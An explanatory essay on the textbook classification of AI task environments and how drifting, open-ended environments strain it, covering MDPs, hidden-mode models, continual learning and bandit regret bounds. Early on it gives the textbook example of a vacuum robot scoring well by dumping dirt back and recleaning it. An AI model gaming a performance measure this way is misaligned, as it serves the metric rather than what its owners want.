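# Non-stationary and open-ended environments and the textbook classification of task environments

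## What does the textbook classification of environments say?

In artificial intelligence, a task environment is the problem an agent faces. It consists of the agent's surroundings, its means of perceiving and changing them, and the standard its designer uses to judge the result. Task environments range from simple ones, such as a crossword puzzle that changes only when the solver writes something in, to a city street that keeps changing whatever the agent does and is full of people with their own plans. A widely taught classification comes from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the fourth edition of a textbook that more than 1,400 schools have used. The classification has seven dimensions, including whether the agent can see everything that matters and whether the world can change while the agent is thinking.

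The first edition of Russell and Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence* (1995) described several kinds of environments. The third edition (2010) gives the full list of seven dimensions in its chapter *Intelligent Agents*, and the fourth keeps the list but changes some of the wording. Neither list has an entry for non-stationary environments, whose rules change over time, or for open-ended ones, which keep producing new kinds of things without a known limit. Whether the seven dimensions cover such environments anyway depends on how each dimension is defined.

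### Agents and task environments

Russell and Norvig define an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators. A percept is what the sensors deliver at a given moment, and the percept sequence is everything the agent has perceived so far. An agent function assigns an action to every possible percept sequence, so it fully describes the agent's outward behavior. Their running example is a robot vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares. It perceives which square it is in and whether that square is dirty, and it can move left, move right, suck up dirt or do nothing. One simple agent function is to suck if the square is dirty and otherwise move to the other square.

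To judge that behavior, the designer needs a performance measure, which scores the sequence of states that the environment goes through. It is easy to choose a bad one. If the measure is the amount of dirt collected in a shift, the robot can score well by dumping the dirt back on the floor and cleaning it up again. Awarding a point for each clean square at each time step is closer to what the owner wants. For every percept sequence, a rational agent selects the action it can expect to maximize the performance measure, given that sequence and any knowledge its designer built in. Because the standard is expected rather than actual performance, a man who looks both ways before crossing an empty street acts rationally even if a cargo door falls off an airliner and kills him.

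The simple vacuum agent is rational if it gets a point per clean square at each step, it knows the layout, and clean squares stay clean. If it also loses a point for every movement, it does badly, because it keeps moving back and forth after the dirt is gone. If dirt can return, a better agent would check the squares from time to time, and if the layout is unfamiliar, it would have to explore. The agent program could be the same in all these cases, which differ only in the task environment.

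Russell and Norvig tell designers to begin by specifying the task environment as fully as possible, under four headings: performance measure, environment, actuators and sensors. For an automated taxi, the performance measure covers safe, fast, legal and comfortable trips and the owner's profit. The environment consists of roads, other traffic, pedestrians and customers. The actuators include the steering, accelerator, brake and horn, and the sensors include cameras, a speedometer and satellite positioning.

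### The seven dimensions

A task environment is *fully observable* if the agent's sensors give it the complete state at each point in time, or at least every aspect relevant to its choice of action. Otherwise it is *partially observable*. A chess player sees the whole board, but an automated taxi cannot detect what other drivers are thinking.

An environment is *single-agent* or *multiagent* depending on whether it contains other objects that should be treated as agents. An object should be treated as an agent if its behavior is best described as maximizing a performance measure that depends on what the first agent does. This is true of a chess opponent and of other cars on the road, but not of a leaf blowing in the wind. Driving is partly cooperative, since everyone gains from avoiding collisions, and partly competitive, since only one car can take a parking space.

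In a *deterministic* environment, the current state and the agent's action completely determine the next state, as in a crossword. Taxi driving is not deterministic, because traffic is never exactly predictable and tires blow out without warning. In the third edition, the opposite of deterministic is *stochastic*.

An *episodic* environment consists of separate rounds. In each round the agent receives one percept and takes one action, which doesn't affect later rounds. Spotting defective parts on an assembly line is an episodic task. In a *sequential* environment, such as chess, an early move can affect everything that follows.

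A *dynamic* environment can change while the agent is deliberating, and a *static* one cannot. Traffic keeps moving while the taxi's software chooses an action, so until the agent decides, it is in effect choosing to do nothing. Russell and Norvig call chess with a clock *semidynamic* because the position stays the same while a player thinks, but the player's time runs down. "Dynamic" here refers to change during deliberation, not to change in the rules of the environment.

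The states of the environment, time, and the agent's percepts and actions can each be *discrete* or *continuous*. Chess has a finite number of positions and a discrete set of moves. A taxi's speed, location and steering angle vary smoothly.

Finally, an environment is *known* if the agent or its designer knows its "laws of physics", meaning the outcome of every action or the probabilities of the possible outcomes. This is different from observability. A solitaire player knows the rules but cannot see the face-down cards, while someone new to a video game may see the entire screen without knowing what the buttons do.

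In *Intelligent Agents*, a table applies these labels to ten familiar tasks. Four of its rows read as follows:

| Task environment | Observable | Agents | Deterministic | Episodic | Static | Discrete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossword puzzle | Fully | Single | Deterministic | Sequential | Static | Discrete |
| Chess with a clock | Fully | Multi | Deterministic | Sequential | Semi | Discrete |
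| Taxi driving | Partially | Multi | Stochastic | Sequential | Dynamic | Continuous |
| Part-picking robot | Partially | Single | Stochastic | Episodic | Dynamic | Continuous |

The table has only six columns of properties because Russell and Norvig do not consider "known" strictly a property of the environment. The hardest combination is partially observable, multiagent, stochastic, sequential, dynamic, continuous and unknown. Taxi driving has all of these features except the last, since the driver mostly knows how roads and cars work. Driving a rented car in an unfamiliar country comes closer to having all seven.

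### From dimensions to designs

According to Russell and Norvig, the dimensions largely determine which agent design is appropriate and which families of techniques apply. For example, observability determines whether a simple reflex agent can work. Such an agent acts on its current percept alone, so that percept must contain everything the decision needs. If the vacuum robot loses its location sensor, it can perceive only "dirty" or "clean". A rule to move left whenever the square is clean then fails forever if the robot starts in the left-hand square. Choosing a direction at random would fix this. A more general solution is to give the agent an internal state that keeps track of what it cannot currently see. To update that state, the agent needs a transition model, which describes how the world changes, and a sensor model, which describes how the state of the world is reflected in its percepts.

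In a fully observable, deterministic and known environment, the solution to a route-finding problem is a fixed list of actions, which the agent can carry out without further observation. If outcomes are uncertain or part of the state is hidden, the agent needs a branching plan whose later steps depend on what it perceives. In some competitive environments, random behavior is rational because opponents can easily exploit a predictable agent.

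Much of the theory that follows from these distinctions uses a single mathematical object, the Markov decision process or MDP. In the notation of *Decision Processes*, a section of David Poole and Alan Mackworth's AI textbook, an MDP consists of:

- a set S of states;
- a set A of actions;
- transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), the chance of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s;
- a reward function R(s, a, s′), the expected immediate reward for that step.

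"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and not on how the agent got there.

*Making Complex Decisions*, a later chapter of Russell and Norvig's third edition, gives an example in which an agent moves on a grid four squares wide and three high, with one square blocked. Each move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and slips to each side with probability 0.1. One exit gives a reward of +1, another gives −1, and every other square gives −0.04. The obvious plan for reaching the +1 exit is up, up, right, right, right. The agent follows that path as intended with probability 0.8⁵ = 0.32768. It could also reach the exit by slipping around the other side of the obstacle, which raises the total probability to 0.32776, so the plan fails about two times in three.

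A solution therefore has to cover every state the agent might reach. Such a solution is called a *policy*, a rule for choosing an action from what the agent has observed. In an MDP the agent observes the state, so a policy is a function π(s) from states to actions. An optimal policy π* maximizes expected total reward. Later rewards are usually discounted, so the agent maximizes the expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1. The best policy depends on the numbers in the model. With a reward of −0.04 per step, the agent on the grid should take the long way round to avoid the −1 exit. If the reward per step is between −0.4278 and −0.085, it should risk the shortcut.

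A partially observable MDP, or POMDP, adds a set of observations o with probabilities P(o | s). The observations depend on the state s but may be noisy or ambiguous. The agent never sees s itself, only the history of its observations, actions and rewards, so its policy has to map histories to actions.

On the seven dimensions, an MDP is sequential, fully observable and stochastic, or deterministic in the special case where every probability is 0 or 1. It has one decision-maker, and any other agents are modeled only as part of the transition probabilities. Time advances one step with each action, so nothing happens while the agent deliberates, which makes the model static in the textbook's sense. The basic examples are discrete, although versions with continuous states and actions exist. An MDP is known if the agent starts out with P and R, and unknown otherwise. *Sequential Problems*, from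 another textbook on decision making, introduces MDPs with a known model and full observability, and later drops both assumptions. A POMDP differs from an MDP only in observability.

The seven dimensions have no separate label for a *stationary* model, in which transitions and rewards do not depend on the time. *Decision Processes* assumes such a model unless it notes otherwise, so P(s′ | s, a) has no t in it. Even when the model is stationary, the best policy may change with time. An agent with three moves left on the grid has to run for the exit, while one with a hundred has time to take the safe route, so the best action in the same square changes as the deadline approaches.

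### The textbook's own reservations

Russell and Norvig describe the scheme as a "crude categorization" with informal definitions and leave more precise statements to later chapters. They also acknowledge that some labels depend on what the task includes. Medical diagnosis is a single-agent problem if the task involves only the disease, but it becomes partly multiagent if it also involves dealing with stubborn patients and skeptical staff. It is episodic if the task is to name a disease from a list of symptoms, and sequential if the task includes ordering tests and following the treatment.

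They have a stronger reservation about the known/unknown distinction, which refers to what the agent or designer knows, so the same game can be known to one player and unknown to another. "Unknown" could therefore cover both an environment with fixed rules that the agent has yet to learn and one whose rules will be different next year. These call for different designs, because an agent can stop learning at some point in the first but not in the second.

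The third edition comes closest to the open world in its examples. *Intelligent Agents* calls the full driving task "extremely open-ended", with no limit to the new combinations of circumstances that can arise. Another example, a program that selects news for a website's visitors, has to change its plans when one news source goes down or a new one comes online. The chapter describes the internet as an environment whose complexity rivals that of the physical world. By contrast, the designer of a robot that inspects parts on a conveyor belt can assume that the lighting never varies, that only familiar kinds of parts will come past, and that the robot can only accept or reject them.

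Even the part-picking robot's environment can change. The table lists part-picking as episodic because the robot normally considers each part in isolation. But *Intelligent Agents* adds that if a large batch of defective parts arrives one day, the robot should notice that the distribution of defects has changed and adjust how it treats later parts. The label "episodic" is still correct by its own definition, since the robot's earlier actions don't affect the next part. However, earlier percepts now carry information about later parts, and a robot designed to judge each part alone, as the label suggests, ignores that information.

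None of these remarks led to a new column in the table, so the taxi's row doesn't record that the task is open-ended. The fourth edition drops the news program, the shift in defects and the phrase about open-endedness. In their place, Russell and Norvig mention a program that trades on auction sites and deals with millions of users and billions of objects, an example that illustrates scale more than change.

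The fourth edition also replaces "stochastic" with "nondeterministic" as the opposite of deterministic, and now uses "stochastic" for a model that attaches explicit probabilities to outcomes. For example, a forecast is stochastic if it gives a 25% chance of rain and nondeterministic if it mentions a chance of rain without a number. The third edition already distinguished outcomes with probabilities from outcomes without them, but used "stochastic" as the default label for environments. Some entries in the table were not updated. Poker and medical diagnosis are still labeled "stochastic" in the version given in Alex's *Task Environments*, a reader's notes on the fourth edition.

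The other change is that Russell and Norvig now allow the performance measure itself to be unknown, because the designer is unsure how to write it down or does not know the eventual user. A taxi driver, for example, does not know at first whether a new passenger wants a fast ride or a gentle one. The agent can learn more by interacting with the person, so Russell and Norvig conclude that such a task is necessarily multiagent. This adds a second thing the agent may not know, but leaves open whether the passenger's preferences stay the same while the agent learns them.

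### Averages over a class of environments

A taxi program tuned to a single simulated street might exploit quirks of that street and drive badly elsewhere, so experiments often use an *environment class*, a set of environments such as streets with different traffic, lighting and weather. In the third edition, an *environment generator* selects environments from the class with certain likelihoods and runs the agent in them. The generator for the vacuum world, for example, sets the dirt pattern and the robot's starting square at random.

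*Intelligent Agents* then defines a rational agent for an environment class as one that maximizes average performance over the class. If V(f, e) is the expected performance of agent function f in environment e, and μ(e) is the probability that the generator selects e, then the rational choice is the f that maximizes the sum of μ(e)V(f, e) over the class. The fourth edition still discusses environment classes and average performance, but omits the generator and this definition.

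The definition is useful because it gives designers a way to measure generality, which is otherwise a vague goal. The result also depends on which class of environments the designer chooses. An agent with the best possible average can still do very badly in an environment to which μ gives little weight, and its behavior in environments outside the class does not count at all. The definition covers rules that change during a run only if the designer included environments with changing rules in the class.

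Russell and Norvig acknowledge that built-in assumptions can fail. They describe the sphex wasp, which drags a caterpillar to its burrow, goes inside to check the burrow, and comes out to fetch the caterpillar. If an entomologist moves the caterpillar a few inches during the check, the wasp drags it back and checks the burrow again, and it will repeat this dozens of times. Their remedy is learning, which they argue can make a rational agent's behavior effectively independent of its prior knowledge, given enough experience. That works if past experience remains a guide to the future. The standard theory of learning from examples assumes that it does, by treating past and future examples as independent draws from the same probability distribution. Some teachers of the subject have made the issue explicit. For example, Dale Schuurmans's notes for a course that assigned readings from the textbook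 list stationary versus non-stationary environments as a separate distinction.

Three features of the open world fit the classification poorly. One is drift, in which the probabilities or rewards change over time, as they do for the part-picking robot when the defects change. The seven dimensions don't include drift, though a defender of the scheme can reply that a changing rule is just a part of the state that the agent cannot see.

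Another is the arrival of new kinds of objects, actions and agents. An MDP begins with a list of states and a list of actions, and a new arrival may not be on either list. This is a harder problem than the taxi's new combinations of circumstances. Russell and Norvig discuss a truck that cannot back into a farm driveway because a loose cow is in the way. An agent that can represent cows, trucks and their relations separately can describe that scene even if it has never encountered it, but it cannot in this way describe a thing for which it has no concept.

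The remaining strain arises when an agent is deployed in environments that differ from the class over which its designer measured its average performance. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, from an online textbook on deep learning, gives an extreme case in which the pictures stay the same, but everything formerly labeled a cat now counts as a dog, and the reverse. No amount of training on the old labels would prepare a classifier for that change. Learning a robust classifier is impossible without some assumption about how the training and deployment conditions are related.

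## Is an environment that drifts just one that is partly hidden?

An environment is *non-stationary* if the rules that produce outcomes, observations or rewards themselves change over time. This is different from being dynamic, which means changing while the agent deliberates, and an environment can have either property without the other:

| | Static | Dynamic |
|---|---|---|
| Stationary | Untimed chess | Taxi driving under fixed rules |
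| Non-stationary | Crosswords whose setters' conventions change over the years | The web |

A crossword solver who learned the abbreviations and kinds of wordplay to expect in one decade will misread clues from another. By contrast, if traffic laws, cars and drivers' habits stay the same, what a taxi's software learned last year still holds. On the web, a page can change after an agent reads it but before it clicks, and over months site owners also redesign menus and change how customers log in or pay.

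A defender of the textbook can accept this distinction and still argue that drift is only hidden state, so the classification does not need an eighth dimension. *Intelligent Agents* notes that a partially observable environment can appear stochastic because the agent cannot see everything that determines the outcome. Similarly, rules may appear to change when they are fixed but depend on something the agent cannot see.

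### Turning drift into hidden state

The simplest way to remove drift from a model is to add the time step to the state. If an MDP's transition probabilities P_t(s′ | s, a) depend on the time step t, we can replace each state s with the pair (t, s), which leads to (t + 1, s′) with probability P_t(s′ | s, a). A single transition function then covers all times. As *Constructing Non-Markovian Decision Process via History Aggregator* (2025) points out, this works for any MDP whose transitions vary with time. However, it enlarges the state space. According to *Non-stationary and Varying-discounting Markov Decision Processes for Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the memory needed for tables of values and policies grows in proportion to the number of time steps. Over a thousand steps, the 11 open squares of Russell and Norvig's grid become 11,000 states.

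An elevator controller needs only a clock to anticipate rush hours that come at the same times every day, but a clock doesn't help when an emergency meeting sends people from all over the building to one floor. For such cases, Choi, Yeung and Zhang (1999), in *An Environment Model for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, proposed the *hidden-mode MDP* for reinforcement learning, where an agent learns a policy from the rewards its actions bring. In a hidden-mode MDP, the environment is always in one of a small number of modes, such as morning rush, evening rush and quiet. Each mode is an ordinary MDP with its own transition probabilities and rewards, and all the modes share the same states and actions. The agent sees the state but not the mode. The mode changes from m to n with a fixed probability x(m, n), whatever the agent does.

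This becomes a POMDP if each pair (m, s) is a hidden state and s is the observation. If y(m, s, a, s′) is the probability of moving from s to s′ after action a in mode m, then the probability of moving from (m, s) to (n, s′) after that action is x(m, n) × y(m, s, a, s′). None of these probabilities depends on time, so the model is stationary but partially observable, which the textbook's observability dimension already covers.

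The part-picking robot provides an example. Suppose that 1% of parts are defective in the normal mode and 20% in a bad mode, and that the odds of the bad mode are 1 to 999 before any parts arrive. A later test shows that three of the last ten parts were defective. If the mode was the same for all ten, each defect multiplies the odds of the bad mode by 0.20/0.01 = 20, and each sound part multiplies them by 0.80/0.99, or about 0.81. The likelihood ratio for the whole batch is

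(0.20/0.01)³ × (0.80/0.99)⁷ ≈ 8,000 × 0.225 = 1,800.

The odds are now 1,800 to 999 in favor of the bad mode, which is a probability of about 0.64.

This estimate affects how the robot should treat the next part. Suppose its camera flags 90% of defective parts and 5% of sound ones. In the normal mode, only about 15% of flagged parts are defective, but in the bad mode about 82% are. If wrongly rejecting a part is as bad as wrongly accepting one, the robot should reject flagged parts whenever the probability of the bad mode is above about 0.22, so it should reject them at the current estimate of 0.64.

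The mode may also change between parts. If bad batches are rare and last 100 parts on average, the robot first lowers its estimated probability of a bad batch from 0.643 to 0.637, in case the batch has just ended. The next test result then raises the estimate to 0.97 if the part is defective, or lowers it to 0.59 if the part is sound. The robot can repeat these two steps for as long as it runs. The estimate keeps changing, but the rules for updating it and acting on it stay the same. It serves as the internal state that Russell and Norvig recommend for partially observable environments.

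### What the agent has to know in advance

The robot could do this without learning anything new because its designer had supplied a list of modes, the defect rate in each, the probabilities of switching between them and the initial odds. The answer is sensitive to these numbers. With initial odds of 1 to 99, the same ten parts would give a probability of 0.95 for the bad mode. The robot assigns zero probability to any mode missing from the list, however many defects arrive.

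An agent can learn some of these numbers from experience. Choi and colleagues adapted a standard algorithm for fitting models with hidden states and tested it on a traffic problem in which cars from both directions must share one lane. The controller chooses which side gets the green light and is penalized whenever a car has to wait. The problem has eight observable states and three modes: more traffic from the left, more from the right, and heavy traffic from both. A hidden-mode model has 393 parameters, while a general POMDP with the same hidden states has 1,152 because it allows mode changes to depend on other things. The hidden-mode algorithm needed less data and ran much faster. On larger problems, with several hundred states and a few modes, the general algorithm could not finish in a reasonable time.

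That efficiency comes from assumptions about how the environment changes. The algorithm must know the number of modes in advance, and the agent's actions must not affect the mode. The second assumption would fail on the shared road if drivers learned to avoid it when the lights kept them waiting. Choi and colleagues also state that learning in a non-stationary environment is impossible if its changes have no regularity. A later paper, *Reinforcement learning in episodic non-stationary markovian environments* (Choi, Zhang and Yeung, 2004), again describes the problem as unsolvable in the worst case without prior knowledge.

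Adding a clock to the state doesn't avoid this difficulty, because it makes the rules fixed only by giving each time step its own rules. An agent that runs continuously then never visits the same state twice, so it cannot estimate the probabilities at step 500 by counting what usually happens there. Experience from step 500 helps at step 501 only if the rules at the two steps are related, for example because the rules change slowly, repeat in a daily cycle or switch among a few modes. Regret bounds, which limit how much reward a learner loses by lagging behind, make "slowly" precise.

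The defender is therefore right that a stationary model always exists, but an agent may not be able to learn or use it. Even when the modes are few and known, treating the problem as a general POMDP can be impractical. Choi, Zhang and Yeung (2001), in *Solving Hidden-Mode Markov Decision Problems*, note that existing POMDP methods can solve hidden-mode problems in principle, but less efficiently than methods designed for them.

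### Agents that never stop learning

If every drifting environment has a stationary description, the difference between drifting and other environments may lie in what a good agent has to do. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2023) takes this approach. It defines an environment as a function that gives the probability of each possible next observation, given the agent's latest action and the whole history of earlier actions and observations. The length of the history gives the current time step, so such a function can represent rules that change on any schedule. The framework has no separate class for non-stationary environments. It classifies a problem as *continual reinforcement learning* if the best agents never stop learning.

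To make "never stop learning" precise, Abel and colleagues begin with a *basis*, a set of simple agents chosen by the designer. A basis might contain every policy a particular neural network can express, one for each setting of its weights. A learning rule selects a member after each new experience, so a learning agent is one that switches among the members. An agent can stop learning if there is some possible history after which it acts like the same member forever. A problem is continual, relative to a given basis, if no optimal agent can stop learning.

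Abel and colleagues give an example with a set of MDPs that share states and actions but differ in rewards and transitions. At each step, the environment has a 0.001 probability of switching to another MDP, and the agent cannot see which one is active. The basis consists of policies that usually take the action with the highest estimated value but act at random 15% of the time. Each MDP has its own best policy, so an agent that settles on one member of the basis will have the wrong policy after a later switch. The researchers tested two versions of Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the value of each action, in an environment with ten MDPs. One version adjusted its estimates by the same proportion throughout, while the other made smaller and smaller adjustments until it stopped learning. Over 250 runs, the version that kept learning earned more reward on average.

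Abel and colleagues prove that, under this definition, changing the basis can turn a continual problem into one that is not continual, except in a special case. For example, if the part-picking robot's basis contains just two rules, "reject flagged parts" and "accept flagged parts", the best robot has to keep switching between them as bad batches come and go. If the basis also contains the rule "work out the probability of the bad mode from the history, and reject flagged parts if it is above 0.22", the best robot can adopt that rule on its first day and keep it forever. An observer would see the same behavior in both cases. Whether the robot is learning about a changing world or keeping track of a hidden part of a fixed one depends on which rules count as simple.

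Abel and colleagues reply that the choice of basis is not arbitrary in practice, because memory and computing power limit what a designer can build. They also prove that no member of the basis is optimal in a continual problem, so the basis must leave something out. This connects continual learning to the agent's limits.

### When the world is too big for the agent

Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton developed this connection in 2024 as the *big world hypothesis*. Amii, a research institute in Alberta, summarized an earlier talk by Javed (Amii, 2023). The hypothesis is that on many problems the world is orders of magnitude larger than the agent, which could not represent the best policy even with infinite data. The agent therefore has to use an approximation, and the one that works best in one part of the world may work badly in another. As the agent moves around, a world with fixed rules can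 look like one whose rules are changing.

*Investigating Experience* (Koop, 2008) shows this effect in a very small world. Twenty squares form a ring, with ten black squares in a row followed by ten white ones. An agent moves at random between neighboring squares and sometimes stops to look at the color. It has to predict how likely it is to see black. It cannot tell which square it is in, and its only memory is a number w, from which it calculates the prediction y = 1/(1 + e^−w). After each look it adds α(c − y) to w, where c is 1 for black and 0 for white. The step size α determines how far a single look moves the prediction.

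The best fixed value of w is 0, which means always predicting 0.5. This gives an average error of 0.69, measured as the negative logarithm of the probability that the agent had assigned to the color it saw. An agent that looked on 80% of steps and used a step size of 8 had an error of 0.10. With that step size, one look at black moves the prediction from 0.5 to 0.98, so the agent in effect assumes that the next square will be the same color as the last one it saw. The error rose to 0.24 when the agent looked on half of the steps and to 0.45 when it looked on a fifth of them. With very large step sizes, the agent did worse than if it had never changed w, because its prediction became so extreme that it needed many looks to correct it after crossing into the other region.

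The rules of this world never change, but an agent that keeps adjusting does much better than the best agent that stops adjusting. Koop also compared two programs that played Go on a five-by-five board. One had learned a single way of evaluating positions, while the other started each game with no knowledge and learned from simulated play during it. The second program won most of the games, although it had less learning time overall. Sutton, Koop and Silver (2007), in *On the Role of Tracking in Stationary Environments*, concluded that continuing to adapt can beat any algorithm that converges, even on a stationary problem.

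A defender of the textbook can object that Koop handicapped the agent on the ring by allowing it only a single number for its memory. Koop acknowledges that the task would be simple if the agent could see which square it was in. Drift that results from a shortage of memory may disappear as computers grow, but there is a limit to this if the agent is part of the world it is trying to model. *Embedded World-Models* (2018), from MIRI, a research institute that studies the theory of AI agents, points out that an agent larger than its environment could store an exact model of it, or of every way it could be. An agent inside the environment cannot do this in any straightforward way, because a complete model would have to include a model of the agent itself that was as big as the whole agent. It therefore cannot simply list every way the rules might drift and assign a probability to each.

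Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) formalize this idea in *The World Is Bigger!* by treating the agent as a finite program running inside a larger computation. One of their examples is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid in which each cell's next color depends only on its present color and those of its eight neighbors. Patterns in this grid can carry out any computation, including an agent's. They prove that such an agent, if it exchanges information with the rest of the grid only through its inputs and outputs, faces a POMDP with infinitely many states. The agent's own memory is finite, so there is always some behavior it cannot produce. The environment is still a fixed POMDP, as the defender of the textbook maintains, but no agent inside it can store the whole model.

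They also prove that an agent whose goal is to maximize *interactivity* does worse if it ever stops learning. Interactivity is high when the agent's future behavior is complex but predictable from its past. If K is the length of the shortest program that produces a sequence, then interactivity is K(future) − K(future | past). K is generally impossible to compute, so the proof approximates interactivity as the amount by which continued learning reduces the agent's prediction errors. An agent that stops learning scores zero on this measure by definition. The theorem therefore doesn't show that an agent inside its environment has to keep learning if it has a more ordinary goal, such as sorting parts.

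In their experiment, all of the non-stationarity came from the agent's own learning, because there was no outside world to change. The agent observed only its own actions and tried to maximize interactivity. When its policy was a network of purely linear layers, it produced a wave of actions whose pattern kept shifting, so its predictions had to keep adapting. A network with a common type of nonlinear unit failed to sustain this behavior.

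### Memory and relearning in Forager

If drift is hidden state, a better memory should help an agent deal with it. *Forager* (Tang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) presents a testbed that lets researchers compare better memory with continued learning. The testbed is a grid whose edges wrap around, where the agent earns or loses points by collecting mushrooms. The agent sees only nearby squares, and the designer can adjust how far it sees and how the rewards change. Tang and colleagues treat changing rewards as a form of partial observability, because the agent cannot see the process that changes them.

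The rules were fixed in their first experiment. Mushrooms worth 30 points grew back slowly in one region, and a mixture worth +1 or −1 each grew back faster in another. The agent used DQN, an algorithm that trains a neural network to estimate the value of each action. With a wide view, it collected the fast-growing mushrooms and crossed over when the 30-point ones had grown back, nearly matching a search program with a full view. With a view seven squares wide, it rarely visited the 30-point region. With a view of three or five squares, it wandered with no apparent purpose. It never learned to check on mushrooms that were out of sight.

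In the next experiment, the rewards switched between two phases every 250,000 steps. In one phase, the agent had to eat purple mushrooms in the top region and avoid the bottom region, where every mushroom was harmful. In the other, it had to eat orange mushrooms in the bottom region and avoid the top. Tang and colleagues tested DQN and PPO, an algorithm that adjusts the policy directly, and both fell well short of the search program. PPO also showed *loss of plasticity*, a decline in a network's ability to learn, and did worse as the switches continued. Several existing treatments helped, but none closed the gap.

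Memory helped more. When its inputs included a fading average of its recent rewards, DQN did as well as it had with the best of those treatments. The most successful learning agent was a version of PPO with a recurrent network, which carries information forward from one step to the next. It showed no loss of plasticity and performed almost as well as the search program.

Tang and colleagues then stopped all learning halfway through the run. The recurrent agent's performance dropped sharply, so it had still been relearning its policy after each switch rather than recognizing the phase and applying what it had already learned. But agents with some memory of past rewards, including the recurrent one, did better than the others after learning stopped, which suggests that they had captured part of the hidden state. The environment had only two phases on a regular schedule, so a recurrent agent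 could in principle have learned to anticipate the switches without relearning after each one. The experiment therefore shows a limit of current learning algorithms.

The hardest version of Forager has four regions, each with its own species of mushroom, whose reward fluctuates over time. When the agent has eaten 10,000 mushrooms of one species, that species dies out and another takes its place, with a new color and a new reward. This violates the hidden-mode MDP's assumption that the agent's actions don't affect the mode. Every version of PPO that Tang and colleagues tried stopped improving early in a run of 10 million steps and performed much worse than the search programs. Adding both kinds of memory helped only modestly.

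### A relation between environment and agent

Once a designer has decided which variables make up the state, it is a matter of fact whether the rules governing them change over time. Crossword setters' conventions changed whether or not a given solver noticed. But with a different choice of variables, the same change can be described as a hidden mode changing under fixed rules. An agent's sensors, memory and computing power limit which variables it can use. Non-stationarity is therefore best understood as a relation between an environment and an agent, and the same environment can be stationary for one agent and non-stationary for another.

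This is not a reason to leave it out of the classification. Russell and Norvig define an environment as dynamic "for that agent", since the street would hardly change while a fast enough taxi program chose its next action. Observability similarly depends on the agent's sensors.

Classifying a drifting environment as "partially observable" also doesn't settle whether an agent can stop learning in it. Solitaire and the web are both partially observable, but an agent that stopped learning would gradually get worse only on the web. The designer needs to know whether there is a fixed policy that will keep working well, is small enough for the agent to store, and can be found with the available knowledge.

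## How much change can a learning agent keep up with?

If no fixed policy keeps working well, an agent must keep learning, and it will always be somewhat behind. How much reward it loses as a result depends on how much the rules change. Much of the theory begins with the *bandit problem*, an MDP with a single state. At each step, an agent chooses one of A actions, called arms after the levers of slot machines, and sees only the reward of the arm it chose. A website faces this problem when it picks one of several headlines to show each visitor and counts a click as the reward.

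### Measuring change and its cost

*Regret* is how much less reward an agent earns than some benchmark. When the rules are fixed, the natural benchmark is the best single arm, but when they drift, this benchmark can hide a large loss. Suppose one headline always gets a click and another never does, and they swap places halfway through 1,000 visits. Either headline alone earns 500 clicks. An agent that shows the first one throughout has no regret against the best fixed choice, although switching at the right moment would have earned 1,000. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014) point out in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards* that this gap can grow in proportion to the length of the run. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Control under Time-Varying Dynamics* (2026) rejects the fixed benchmark for the same reason.

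*Dynamic regret* instead compares the agent with the best choice at each moment. If μₜ(a) is the expected reward of arm a at step t, and aₜ is the arm the agent chooses, then its dynamic regret over T steps is the expected value of

Σₜ [maxₐ μₜ(a) − μₜ(aₜ)].

The *variation budget* V limits the total change in the rewards:

Σₜ maxₐ |μₜ₊₁(a) − μₜ(a)| ≤ V.

The swap of headlines uses 1 unit of budget. A thousand changes of 0.001 each would use the same amount.

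Besbes and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, every method has a dynamic regret of at least order (AV)^(1/3) T^(2/3). The exponents can be derived from an example in which the run is divided into batches of L steps and, in each batch, one randomly chosen arm gives a slightly higher average reward than the others, by ε. Detecting this difference takes about 1/ε² observations, so if ε is about 1/√L, the batch ends at about the time the agent could have found the better arm. The agent loses about √L per batch, or T/√L over the whole run. Shorter batches increase this loss but use more of the budget, because T/L changes of size 1/√L add up to T/L^(3/2). Setting that total equal to V gives L = (T/V)^(2/3) and a loss of V^(1/3) T^(2/3).

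A simple method nearly achieves this rate by restarting a standard bandit algorithm from scratch after every batch of roughly (T/V)^(2/3) steps. In simulations with two arms and a budget of 3, Besbes and colleagues found that the method's regret grew roughly as T^0.70, close to the predicted T^(2/3). When the rules are fixed, good algorithms have regret of order √T, which grows more slowly.

If drift never stops and the rewards change by v at every step, the budget is vT and the bound becomes (Av)^(1/3) T, a constant loss per step. With eight arms (A = 8) and v = 0.001, that loss is 0.2 per step, ignoring constant factors. With v = 0.000001, it is 0.02, so slowing the drift a thousandfold reduces the loss only tenfold. *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?* (Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli, 2024) concludes that under continuous gradual change, an agent's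 average loss can shrink toward zero only if the environment settles down.

### Learning from a sliding window

Instead of restarting, an agent can drop its oldest experience a little at a time. Chen, Zhou and Li (2026), in *SkillShift-Bench*, analyze a method of this kind called SWOP. It is an idealized model of a web agent that reuses skills, such as a learned procedure for filtering a list of orders. The agent works for K episodes of H steps each, and the website can change between episodes. Before each episode, the agent prepares as follows:

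1. It selects its records of the last W episodes and ignores everything older.
2. For each action in each state, it averages the rewards in those records and counts how often each next state followed.
3. It adds a bonus for uncertainty to each estimated reward. If the action appears N times in the records, the bonus is roughly proportional to 1/√(N + 1).
4. It plans backward from the last step of the episode, giving each action a value equal to its estimated reward, its bonus and the value of what is likely to follow.

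During the episode, the agent favors actions with high values and those its skill library recommends. The window then moves forward by one episode and the process repeats.

The bonus makes the agent try actions it knows little about. As old records of a neglected action leave the window, N falls and the bonus rises, so the agent becomes more likely to check whether the action has improved.

The length of the window involves a compromise. A long window averages out noise but contains records made under obsolete rules. A short one is up to date but has few examples of each action. Leaving out constants, logarithms and the size of the problem, the regret bound is

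K/√W + WV.

The first term accounts for noise and the second for drift, since each change distorts the estimates until the older records leave the window, W episodes later. For MDPs, V counts changes in transition probabilities as well as rewards. Chen and colleagues multiply the transition changes by H, because reaching the wrong state can affect rewards for the rest of the episode.

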